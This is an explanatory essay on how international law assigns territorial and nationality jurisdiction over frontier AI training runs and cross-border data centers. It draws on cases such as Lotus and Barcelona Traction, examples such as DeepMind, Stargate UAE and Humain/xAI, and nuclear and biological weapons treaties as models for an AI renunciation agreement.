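# Territorial and nationality jurisdiction over frontier AI labs and data centers that cross borders

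## What is a state giving up, and whom can its law reach?

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for people and companies and to compel them to obey. States base it mainly on territory (the conduct happens on their soil) or nationality (the person or company responsible is theirs). Both usually give jurisdiction over a bakery or a coal mine to the same state, but they often give jurisdiction over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, to different states, because a company that trains such models may have its researchers, parent company and computers in different countries. These differences would start to matter if states agreed to limit the technology. Some might join as renouncing states, promising not to develop frontier AI at all, and each would need to know whose work its promise covers.

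A renouncing state's government may train nothing itself but have an American-owned lab in its capital, just as London has Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. One of the state's own companies may also rent a cluster (a large set of linked AI chips) in the Gulf and train its model there, so that nothing forbidden happens at home. If the state's promise binds only the government, the lab and the company can both carry on as before, and the renunciation is close to worthless. If it covers everyone the state's law can reach, the government must police an American multinational at home and a domestic company overseas.

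### What the promise would cover

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one example of what a state might renounce. This illustrative text, from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Training above such a limit is frontier training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be reported to a new international agency before they start. A separate article restricts research towards stronger systems.

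The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be housed in a declared facility open to inspectors. At its theoretical peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hosting rule applies to much smaller operations than the training ban does. The draft describes its numbers as guesses, and a real agreement might well cover less.

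Under the draft, each state promises not to conduct banned training or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct it. The draft defines sixteen terms, including "H100-equivalent", but not "jurisdiction". It therefore leaves open whether a cluster that a company rents in the Gulf is within the jurisdiction of the company's home state, the state whose nationality it has. The answer has to come from general international law, which predates computers and is more permissive than people tend to expect.

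### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers separate prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules for conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel obedience. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested that Turkey had no jurisdiction to prosecute him, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1927.

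France argued that Turkey had to point to some rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges agreed with Turkey and drew a distinction that is still central to the subject. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. But on its own territory it may apply its laws and its courts to things that happened abroad, and international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so. Turkey could therefore try Demons because he had come ashore in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest him.

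The same distinction applies to the rented cluster. A renouncing state may make it a crime for its company to carry out frontier training in the Gulf, but it may not send inspectors into the building or cut the power unless the host state (the state where the facility is located) agrees. Without that consent, it has to act within its own territory by fining the company, freezing its accounts, or prosecuting its directors when they return. These penalties are a strong threat to a firm whose money and managers are at home, but a weak one to a firm that keeps little there.

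### The links that justify a claim

A government defending a law that reaches abroad will usually want a firmer legal basis than the absence of a prohibition. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the commonly recognized grounds for jurisdiction to data centers, relying on the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a standard American summary. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate a data center inside its borders, whoever owns it, just as it may regulate a foreign-owned chemical plant. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so a state that bans frontier training can apply the ban to one of its companies training a model in the Gulf.

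A state's law can also reach foreigners who act abroad. The effects principle extends territorial jurisdiction to acts abroad that have effects within the state. In *Lotus*, for example, the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Permanent Court of International Justice treated like Turkish soil, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed there. By the same reasoning, someone who disables a hospital's computers from another country has committed an offence where the hospital is. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.

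Neither the effects doctrine nor the protective principle fits frontier training very well. In *Lotus*, eight people had died before Turkey arrested anyone, whereas a training run has typically harmed nobody at the moment a government would want to stop it. The run poses a risk, possibly an enormous one, but it is unclear how much risk counts as an effect. The protective principle is better suited to harm that has not happened yet, but at its broadest it would let every worried government legislate for every lab on Earth, which the labs' own governments would hardly accept. Territory and nationality are much safer bases for jurisdiction. Even under the restrictive theory set out in *Lotus*, in which criminal law stops at the border unless a special rule extends it, jurisdiction over a state's own nationals abroad was one of the recognized exceptions.

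Several states can have good claims to jurisdiction over the same data center. In a sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies were the operators of 48% by investment value. An operator runs the data center or sells its computing power, and may be neither its owner nor its user. The figure is rough because it relies on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024 and many projects had no identifiable operator. Still, it suggests that a great deal of computing power is hosted in one state and operated by a company from another, and each state has a recognized basis for making rules. According to Richardson and colleagues, which state prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

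### Which state a company belongs to

People mostly get their nationality by birth. For companies, states have used three tests: the law under which the company is incorporated, the place from which managers actually run it (its real seat), and the nationality of those who own or control it. A multinational can easily have a different nationality under each test.

The leading case began in February 1948, when a Spanish court declared the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company bankrupt. The company supplied power in Catalonia but was incorporated in Canada, and by Belgium's count Belgian investors held about 88% of the shares. Belgium sued Spain for the investors' losses through diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up its national's grievance against another state as its own claim. The International Court of Justice (1970) held that the right to bring such a claim belonged to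 Canada, even though Canada had stopped pressing the case years before. The traditional rule assigns a company to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some governments protect a company only if its management or most of its shareholders are also from their country, but found that no test of that kind had won general acceptance.

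A subsidiary therefore usually has a different nationality from its foreign parent, because the parent is only a shareholder and shareholders' nationality does not determine the company's. According to the International Court of Justice, the electricity group's Toronto parent formed some of its subsidiaries under Canadian law and the rest under Spanish law, so the group included companies of two nationalities.

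This changes both opening cases. If the American-owned lab is a company incorporated in the renouncing state, it is a national of that state, which can regulate it on grounds of both territory and nationality. A branch office would remain American, since a branch has no legal existence apart from the company. In the rented-cluster case, however, if the renouncing state's firm sets up a Gulf subsidiary to do the training, that subsidiary is not a national of the renouncing state under the traditional rule.

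The 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection offer a partial remedy for shell companies. The United Nations International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law, accepted incorporation as the basic test in these articles but added an exception. A company belongs to another state instead if foreign nationals control it, it does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its seat of management and financial control are both in that other state. A Gulf subsidiary consisting of a mailbox and a bank account would probably meet these conditions and revert to the renouncing state. A subsidiary that employs engineers and runs its own data hall would not, nor would a London lab full of researchers.

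*Barcelona Traction* carries less weight here than its fame suggests. The judges were deciding who may bring a claim for a company, which is a separate question from who may give it orders, and they expressly tied their rule to diplomatic protection. The International Court of Justice also described how governments in both world wars looked past companies' legal form to their enemy owners, and how national courts "lift the corporate veil" (disregard a company's separate legal existence) to stop people evading their obligations. American export law has its own headquarters and ownership tests. Richardson and colleagues also sorted well-known operators by headquarters, so their 48% may well include local subsidiaries that the incorporation rule would assign to the host state. More simply, a home state can order the parent, which is its national, not to let the subsidiary train models, whatever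 the subsidiary's nationality.

### From a right to a duty

*Lotus* left states free to extend their laws abroad, and a state does not break international law by choosing not to. So a state could have full legal power over its company's Gulf cluster and lawfully leave that power unused. For the renunciation to reach private firms, something must oblige states to use it.

A firm's conduct may count as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. The International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its organs, from the cabinet down to local authorities. It is also responsible for private bodies that exercise public powers given to them by law, and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Nationality or incorporation alone is not enough, because every state would then be liable for whatever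 its citizens and companies did anywhere.

A state needs a high degree of control over a group before the group's acts count as the state's own. In its 1986 judgment on the American-backed rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a dependent force, did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but it was answering a different question. The conduct of state-owned companies is likewise presumed to be their own, unless they exercise public authority or the government uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A sovereign wealth fund's stake in a data center firm would therefore not make the firm's training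 runs acts of the state, although a ministry's order to start a run would make that run one.

A state can also be at fault for what it failed to do about private conduct. If a mob storms an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the mob's acts, but it is responsible if it fails to protect the building or retake it. The state owes due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent private harm, not a guarantee against it. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in its 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that private emissions are not the state's acts, but that a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating private emitters under its jurisdiction. Clifford Chance's summary, *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard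 the climate* (2025), likewise treats inadequate regulation of private actors as a possible breach.

Someone will presumably make this argument about AI, and it might have some success against a state that ignored an obvious danger in a lab on its own soil, but it would not establish as much as a renunciation would. General international law sets no ceiling on training runs, let alone a duty to impose one on companies abroad. A court could hardly derive a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP from a general duty to take care, so the states have to write the duty into a treaty.

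By treaty, states already regulate private firms working beyond any border. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. The sponsor must be the state of the company's nationality, and if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The treaty binds only states, so sponsors must write its rules into their own law. They also have a "responsibility to ensure" that their miners comply. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interprets this as a duty of due diligence. The state must use adequate means and "do the utmost", but a miner's breach does not automatically put the state in breach. A sponsor is not liable for damage its miner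 causes if it has adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably suited to securing compliance.

A duty of that kind is demanding. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out in a note on the opinion that due diligence may require more of a state as the activity becomes riskier. States that had renounced frontier AI because they thought it a grave danger would find it hard to argue that light supervision was reasonable.

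Firms are easier to supervise from a distance on the seabed, though, because no state governs it and a sponsoring state has no host state to contend with. The Gulf cluster is on another state's territory. If that state's government welcomes the cluster, the renouncing state can still license its companies' foreign training, demand records from the parent company and punish lies, but it cannot go in and count the chips.

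## Where does a cross-border training run take place, and whose is it?

Besides chips, a training run needs a building with a large power supply, a company that keeps the machines working, a developer whose model it is, engineers who design and start the run, and someone to pay for it. The run produces a file that has to be stored. Each part can be in a different country, and the engineers may never visit the building.

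### The parts of a run

Engineers first write the code, gather text and other data, and choose the size of the model. They copy the code and data to a cluster and start the job, usually over a network connection. The chips then work through the data in batches. After each batch, they calculate how to change the model's weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its answers) to improve its predictions slightly, then combine their results and update the weights. This can go on for weeks or months, while the engineers watch for faults and restart from a saved copy of the weights when something breaks.

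A training run is most naturally located where the chips are. A treaty limit in FLOP counts arithmetic, which happens in the chips, so a run on a cluster in Abu Dhabi is within the territorial jurisdiction of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). But engineers might start that run from London, and states commonly claim territorial jurisdiction over conduct that begins on their soil and finishes abroad. Two states can therefore have a territorial claim to the same run, apart from any claims based on nationality.

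Nationality can give several more states jurisdiction. The data center's owner, its operator and the developer may be companies from three different states, and the engineers may be nationals of others. Financing is a weaker basis for jurisdiction over the run. Under the incorporation rule, a company does not take on its shareholders' nationality, and a lender's connection to the company is even more remote, but a state can regulate what its own banks and funds finance.

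The finished weights have no nationality. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy to another continent in under half an hour. A model may therefore end up in a state that had nothing to do with training it.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The English High Court came close to deciding where a training run takes place. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company based in London, in January 2023. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a huge collection of pictures from the web, including Getty photographs. British copyright law restricts copying done in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that at least some of the training or development happened there. Stability said it had trained the model abroad, on computers rented from Amazon. In December 2023 the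 court refused to dismiss the claim early because the evidence about where the work took place was incomplete and partly inconsistent.

Getty dropped the training claim in June 2025, near the end of the trial, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. The defendant was incorporated in England and had its head office in London, but it avoided an English claim about training because the chips were elsewhere.

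The case is weaker authority than this outcome suggests. Because Getty gave up the point, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did not have to rule on what would count as training in Britain, or whether an engineer in London directing machines overseas would be enough. The result also depended on the wording of one statute. Parliament could have used nationality jurisdiction to forbid British companies to copy pictures anywhere in the world, but it had not.

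The judgment of 4 November 2025 dealt instead with the model's weights, which Getty argued were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country by offering the model to British users. Under the statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, wherever it was actually made. The judge accepted that an intangible thing like a model could be an "article", but held that these weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. The appeal does not reopen the question of where training took place.

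A renouncing state worried about models arriving from abroad could use the import rule, whatever happens to it in copyright, and treat imported weights as though they had been trained at home.

### Google DeepMind

Like Stability, Google DeepMind has a well-known London office, which is poor evidence of where its models are trained. Google formed the research organization in 2023 by combining DeepMind with its Google Brain team. The British company inside it is DeepMind Technologies Limited, which has its registered office in London. Its immediate parent, DeepMind Holdings Limited, is also British, but the companies above them, Google LLC and Alphabet, are American. Under the incorporation rule, DeepMind Technologies is therefore a British national with an American ultimate owner.

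Alphabet pays for DeepMind's research. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows turnover of £1,325 million, all of it payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development. The price includes a profit margin, as an outside contractor's would. Google LLC has also promised in writing to support DeepMind financially for at least a year.

According to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website, other Alphabet companies directly employ the whole workforce. They recharge the cost to the British company, DeepMind Technologies, whose staff and related costs came to £1,012 million in 2024. An order from the British government to DeepMind Technologies would therefore go to a company that does not legally employ the people doing its work. This is awkward but not a serious obstacle, because anyone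 working in London is under British territorial jurisdiction, whoever pays their salary.

DeepMind Technologies owns almost no computers. Its information technology equipment originally cost £709,000, less than a modest AI cluster, and its book value was zero by the end of 2024. The company reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating. That is an average of about 840 kilowatts, and a 200-megawatt data center would use the same amount of energy in 37 hours. The figure is good evidence that the British company runs no large training cluster. However, it covers only operations that DeepMind itself controls and would exclude any Google data center, even a nearby one, so it is not evidence of where Google trains its models.

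Excluding staff and related costs, DeepMind's administration expenses fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. DeepMind attributes the fall in its expenses to lower recharges from other group companies. Alphabet may well have been recharging it for computing time, but the accounts give no breakdown, and an accounting charge would not show which country the computers were in.

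Google's model reports give more detail about the hardware. The 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0, Google's main family of models, describes training the largest version on the company's own chips, called TPUs, in "multiple datacenters". The chips are grouped in pods of 4,096. Each pod holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and the pods combine their results before the next step. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar arrangement with newer pods of 8,960 chips, again spread over several data centers.

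A Gemini run is therefore a single process that takes place in several buildings at once. None of these reports identifies the countries. Most of Google's data centers are in the United States, so the best guess is that the training happens there. Google opened a data center at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in September 2025, but neither the accounts nor the model reports place any Gemini training there. If the buildings were in different countries, each country would host only part of the computation, and splitting a run this way could become a method of evasion.

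The researchers are easier to locate than the chips, though they can also move. Google is concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). According to the newspaper's summary, senior people such as Koray Kavukcuoglu have moved there and some London staff are leaving. Google replied that London remains an important hub. OpenAI, another American lab, also has staff in Britain. Its British arm had an average of 110 in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026).

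Britain can be confident that it has jurisdiction over a British research company and many people who help design frontier models, but it may not have jurisdiction over the training runs. If Britain promised to give up frontier training and interpreted that promise as covering only runs on chips in Britain, Google might not have to change anything.

### Stargate UAE

The Gulf has the opposite arrangement, with chips located there and developers based abroad. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes this first phase as part of the largest AI campus outside the United States, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium of American partners.

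Under the plan the partners announced for Stargate UAE, G42 would build the site, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips, with Cisco and Japan's SoftBank also taking part. The site and its builder are therefore Emirati, while both operators and the most likely model developer are American.

G42 is also close to the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. As with the sovereign wealth fund in the previous section, these ties would not by themselves make G42's conduct attributable to the state, but they would make it hard for the UAE to claim it didn't know what happened in the buildings.

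Much less capacity exists than has been announced. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, so power supply is another reason to be cautious about the timetable.

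Even 200 megawatts would be ample for frontier training as the illustrative treaty in the previous section defines it. If each H100 chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site could hold 100,000 of them. At their theoretical peak, these chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three hours. Real runs get perhaps 40% of peak, so reaching the limit would take about seven hours, or less with newer chips.

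It is less clear whether anyone intends to train models there. Larry Ellison of Oracle has talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has talked about exporting AI services. Both sound more like running finished models for customers than training new ones. OpenAI's recent agreements in Abu Dhabi also concern deploying AI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) lists them as covering energy, investment and public-sector uses. But the same chips can generally both train and run models. A user with enough of them could start a training run without altering the building, and the host government might not notice unless it had arranged to be told.

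The UAE may also split the campus across several sites. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces after the war broke out in February 2026, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, says officials have been redrawing the plan since the attacks. The single 10-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground. The first phase would stay where it is, near Al Dhafra Air Base, with added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

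Dispersal would change very little legally, because every site would still be in the UAE, which would have the same territorial jurisdiction over twenty buildings as over one. But it could make inspection much harder. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. If computing for customers shared those sites, inspectors checking for a forbidden training run would need access to some of the most secret places in the country, and the government would probably be reluctant to let foreigners in.

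The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for American chips. Lee notes that regional funds are also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Emirati money may thus pay for training in America while American companies operate chips in Abu Dhabi. If funding alone determined whose a training run was, the UAE could claim a share of OpenAI's runs everywhere, which nobody seems to want.

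### A Saudi cluster for xAI

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. In November 2025, Humain and xAI, the American developer founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, announced that they would develop a data center of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia and that xAI would use its computing power.

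xAI, an American company, would use a data center in Saudi Arabia, an arrangement similar to the one in Abu Dhabi. It is not settled whether xAI or Humain would operate the machines. If xAI did, both the developer and the operator would be American nationals. If Humain did, American law would reach the run only through xAI, and the people able to shut the machines down would answer to the Saudi government. The announced plan was for computing power in general, so xAI may only serve models from the site and train them in the United States.

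The table sets the three cases side by side. The entries for the Gulf describe announced plans and assume that training takes place there.

| Part of the run | Google DeepMind | Stargate UAE | Humain and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Several Google data centers, countries undisclosed | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
| Data center's owner | Google (US) | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia), perhaps jointly with xAI |
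| Operator | Google (US) | OpenAI and Oracle (US) | Unclear |
| Developer | Google (US), buying research from its British subsidiary | OpenAI (US) | xAI (US) |
| Staff who design and launch the run | London, California and elsewhere | Mainly US | Mainly US |
| Money | Alphabet (US) | Emirati and foreign partners | Saudi and foreign investors |
| Finished weights | Wherever Google stores them | Wherever OpenAI stores them | Wherever xAI stores them |

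The United States appears in every column, usually several times. The practical difficulty for most renouncing states is that a promise about their own territory and companies may apply to only one or two rows of a run that is otherwise American.

### How often the operator is foreign

London and the Gulf are conspicuous cases and might be unusual. The best attempt at a wider count is the study of 775 data center projects outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries, mostly with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and found projects in 123 of them. They counted both planned and existing projects, and included supercomputers and public clouds as well as ordinary data centers. Investment in the projects totals about $360 billion.

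American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of investment value, so the companies evidently run a fairly small number of very large sites. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, accounting for 5% of the value, a figure that is probably too low because China publishes little about its computing.

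The biggest gap in the data is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the total value. The American share by value could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Even the lower figure is large, so the main finding holds, at least for this sample.

A bigger worry is that the data predate both Stargate UAE and the xAI plan. Stargate UAE alone costs $30 billion, about 8% of the dataset's total value, so a few new projects could shift the percentages considerably. Investment is also an imperfect proxy for computing power, since the costs of land, labor and imported equipment vary by country.

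Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take the 54% that is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The sum is correct, but it mixes two kinds of measurement. The 54% is a share of the capacity of hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies run, while the 48% is a share of reported investment in a much more varied group of projects. It is better to treat 76% as a sign that the American claim is very broad than as a number to write into a policy.

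A data center's operator and the developer using it can have different nationalities. For example, a French developer can rent machines in Finland from Microsoft. The study would record that site as American-operated, which is the right label for judging whether Washington could order Microsoft to switch the machines off, but it would not help determine whether French companies were keeping a commitment France had made.

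### Three levels of sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bóxī Wú of the Oxford Internet Institute, approaches the same problem from the host state's side. It distinguishes three levels at which a country can control AI computing: whether the data centers are on its territory, whether its own companies own them, and whether the chip vendor is domestic. A country can have the first level of control and largely lack the other two. The UAE, with American operators and Nvidia chips, is roughly in that position, although G42's role gives it some control at the second level.

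The third level has no counterpart in the jurisdiction rules of the previous section. A training run in Abu Dhabi does not become American conduct because Nvidia designed the chips. However, a vendor's home state can still block the chips' export, which gives it a great deal of practical power. In the 775-project study, Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed ones.

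An earlier Oxford study, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, shows how uneven the first level is. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that six large American and Chinese providers had 187 cloud regions (local groups of data centers) in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the graphics chips that developers use for AI. China had 27 of those, the United States 22, the United Kingdom two, and Saudi Arabia one, with chips from 2017. The UAE had three cloud regions, none with suitable chips.

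Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host states are better placed than others to impose rules on AI, which fits the division in *Lotus* between making rules and enforcing them. But they count regions, so a region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Maps of this kind also go out of date quickly. The UAE had no such region in 2023, but a one-gigawatt cluster has since been planned there.

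The Oxford levels leave out the developer and its staff, who matter for a renunciation. A country could own every data center on its soil, fill them with chips of its own design, and still have a national company training a frontier model on another continent. The 2023 census excluded Google's TPUs, a narrower gap that matters for London because the data on the two British regions don't cover the chips on which Google trains Gemini.

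## How do weapons treaties divide the duty between territory and nationality?

Like an AI training run, a chemical weapons plant can involve several countries. The building may be in one, the engineering firm may be from another, and the chemists may come from several more. Treaty negotiators have had to decide which of these connections oblige a state to act. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly covers what governments themselves do. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention added a duty to prevent violations by anyone on a state's territory, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added a duty to apply criminal law to a state's citizens anywhere in the world. None of the three as plainly requires a state to stop its companies from committing violations abroad.

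### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known case of states renouncing a technology. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and treats every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

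Article II's promise covers only the government's own conduct. It does not mention companies or citizens, and no other article requires a criminal law against private bomb-making. Under the general rules of attribution, a private workshop's conduct is not normally attributed to the state, so a government could argue that it had manufactured nothing. This omission mattered little in 1968, when governments ran or closely supervised most work with weapons-usable material, but it would matter a great deal for frontier AI, because private companies do most of the training. A state that copied Article II to renounce frontier AI might be giving up only training that its government had never planned to do.

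The NPT is also unclear about whether non-nuclear-weapon states may assist another state's weapons program, and lawyers disagree on the question. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state build a bomb, but Article II contains no matching ban for non-nuclear-weapon states.

The argument that non-nuclear-weapon states may help others acquire nuclear weapons relies on the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafters put a broad ban on giving assistance in Article I, which binds nuclear-weapon states. They left it out of Article II, which binds non-nuclear-weapon states, even though that article deals with *receiving* assistance. After *Lotus*, it is natural to conclude that a state remains free to do what it has not promised to avoid.

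Those who disagree point to the treaty's purpose. According to the preamble, the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, and states must carry out their treaties in good faith. On this view, a country that has renounced nuclear weapons could hardly be acting in good faith if it offered to design them for its neighbors. Article III also forbids every party, nuclear or not, from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless international inspectors can monitor the material. It would be strange for the treaty to restrict peaceful supply in this way but let the same supplier help freely with a weapon.

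General international law resolves part of the dispute. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrong that would also be wrong for the helper. A non-nuclear-weapon state that helps another one build a bomb is at fault because the recipient is breaking Article II of the NPT. But if the recipient never joined the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan did not, it does not break the treaty by building weapons, so the rule on complicity does not apply. The argument from purpose is still fairly strong in that case, since the help could create a new nuclear power. It is much weaker for help to one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, whose arsenals the treaty does not prohibit.

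An AI agreement with similar wording would face the weak case immediately. If Britain renounced frontier training and the United States did not, researchers in London could design a model that Google trains lawfully in America. Whether Britain had to stop them would depend on a ban on assistance that the NPT's drafters did not write for renouncing states.

### Safeguards that follow the material

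Article III of the NPT covers private activity differently, by requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the IAEA's standard agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

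The territorial part of this formula covers a reactor on the state's territory even if a foreign company owns it. "Control anywhere" extends the duty to a facility that the state runs abroad, but the formula does not list a private company's nationality as a basis for the duty. If a Belgian firm operated a fuel plant in Brazil, Brazil would have to place the material under safeguards. Belgium would have to do so only if it had jurisdiction over the activity or controlled it.

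The state must also keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which the IAEA checks with independent measurements. In practice, this forces governments to regulate private operators, because a government cannot report what a company holds unless the company has to disclose it.

When a state exports nuclear material, it notifies the IAEA, which ends safeguards under that state's agreement once the recipient state has assumed responsibility, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of INFCIRC/153. One state should therefore be responsible for each batch of material at any time, without anyone having to determine the company's nationality.

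An AI agreement could copy this for chips, which have a physical location. It would work less well for training. A developer can rent a cluster in another country without shipping anything there, so there may be no export at which one government hands responsibility to another. The nuclear system also depends on nearly every host state having its own safeguards agreement. If an AI agreement organized by territory had few members, companies could train models in many places where no state had a duty to report them.

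### Research the state pays for, and research it does not

INFCIRC/153 concentrates on material that states declare. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed the weakness of that approach, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt alongside their existing agreements. According to an IAEA overview, the protocol mainly aims to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Those activities include research that does not yet use nuclear material, such as work on a new enrichment machine.

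Under Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, a state's duty to declare nuclear fuel-cycle research depends on the state's involvement in it. The state must declare research anywhere in the world that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that is carried out on its behalf. For other research, the duty covers only work inside the state on the most sensitive subjects: enrichment, reprocessing (the recovery of plutonium or uranium from used fuel), and the processing of certain kinds of waste. For this work, the state only has to "make every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

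The duty is strict for state-backed work and a form of due diligence for private work, because it depends on what a government can be expected to know. A ministry that funds research in another country has the contracts, so it has little excuse for failing to report that research, but it may know nothing about a private laboratory in its own capital.

Article 2 leaves a gap that matters for a rented cluster. It does not require a home state to declare private research that a company does abroad without that state's money, authorization or control. The host state may have to declare the research if it has its own Additional Protocol and the subject is sensitive enough.

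If the same test were applied to AI, funding alone would trigger the duty to report, although in the Nicaragua case heavy subsidies were not enough to attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States. A Gulf state whose sovereign fund paid for training in the United States might have to declare those runs. If a renouncing state began licensing its companies' foreign training, each licensed run would be "specifically authorized" and move into the strict category. However, the Additional Protocol only requires a state to report an activity, not to stop it.

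### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes beyond the NPT by requiring states to regulate what others do. Under Article IV, each state must do whatever is needed to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, obtaining or keeping biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

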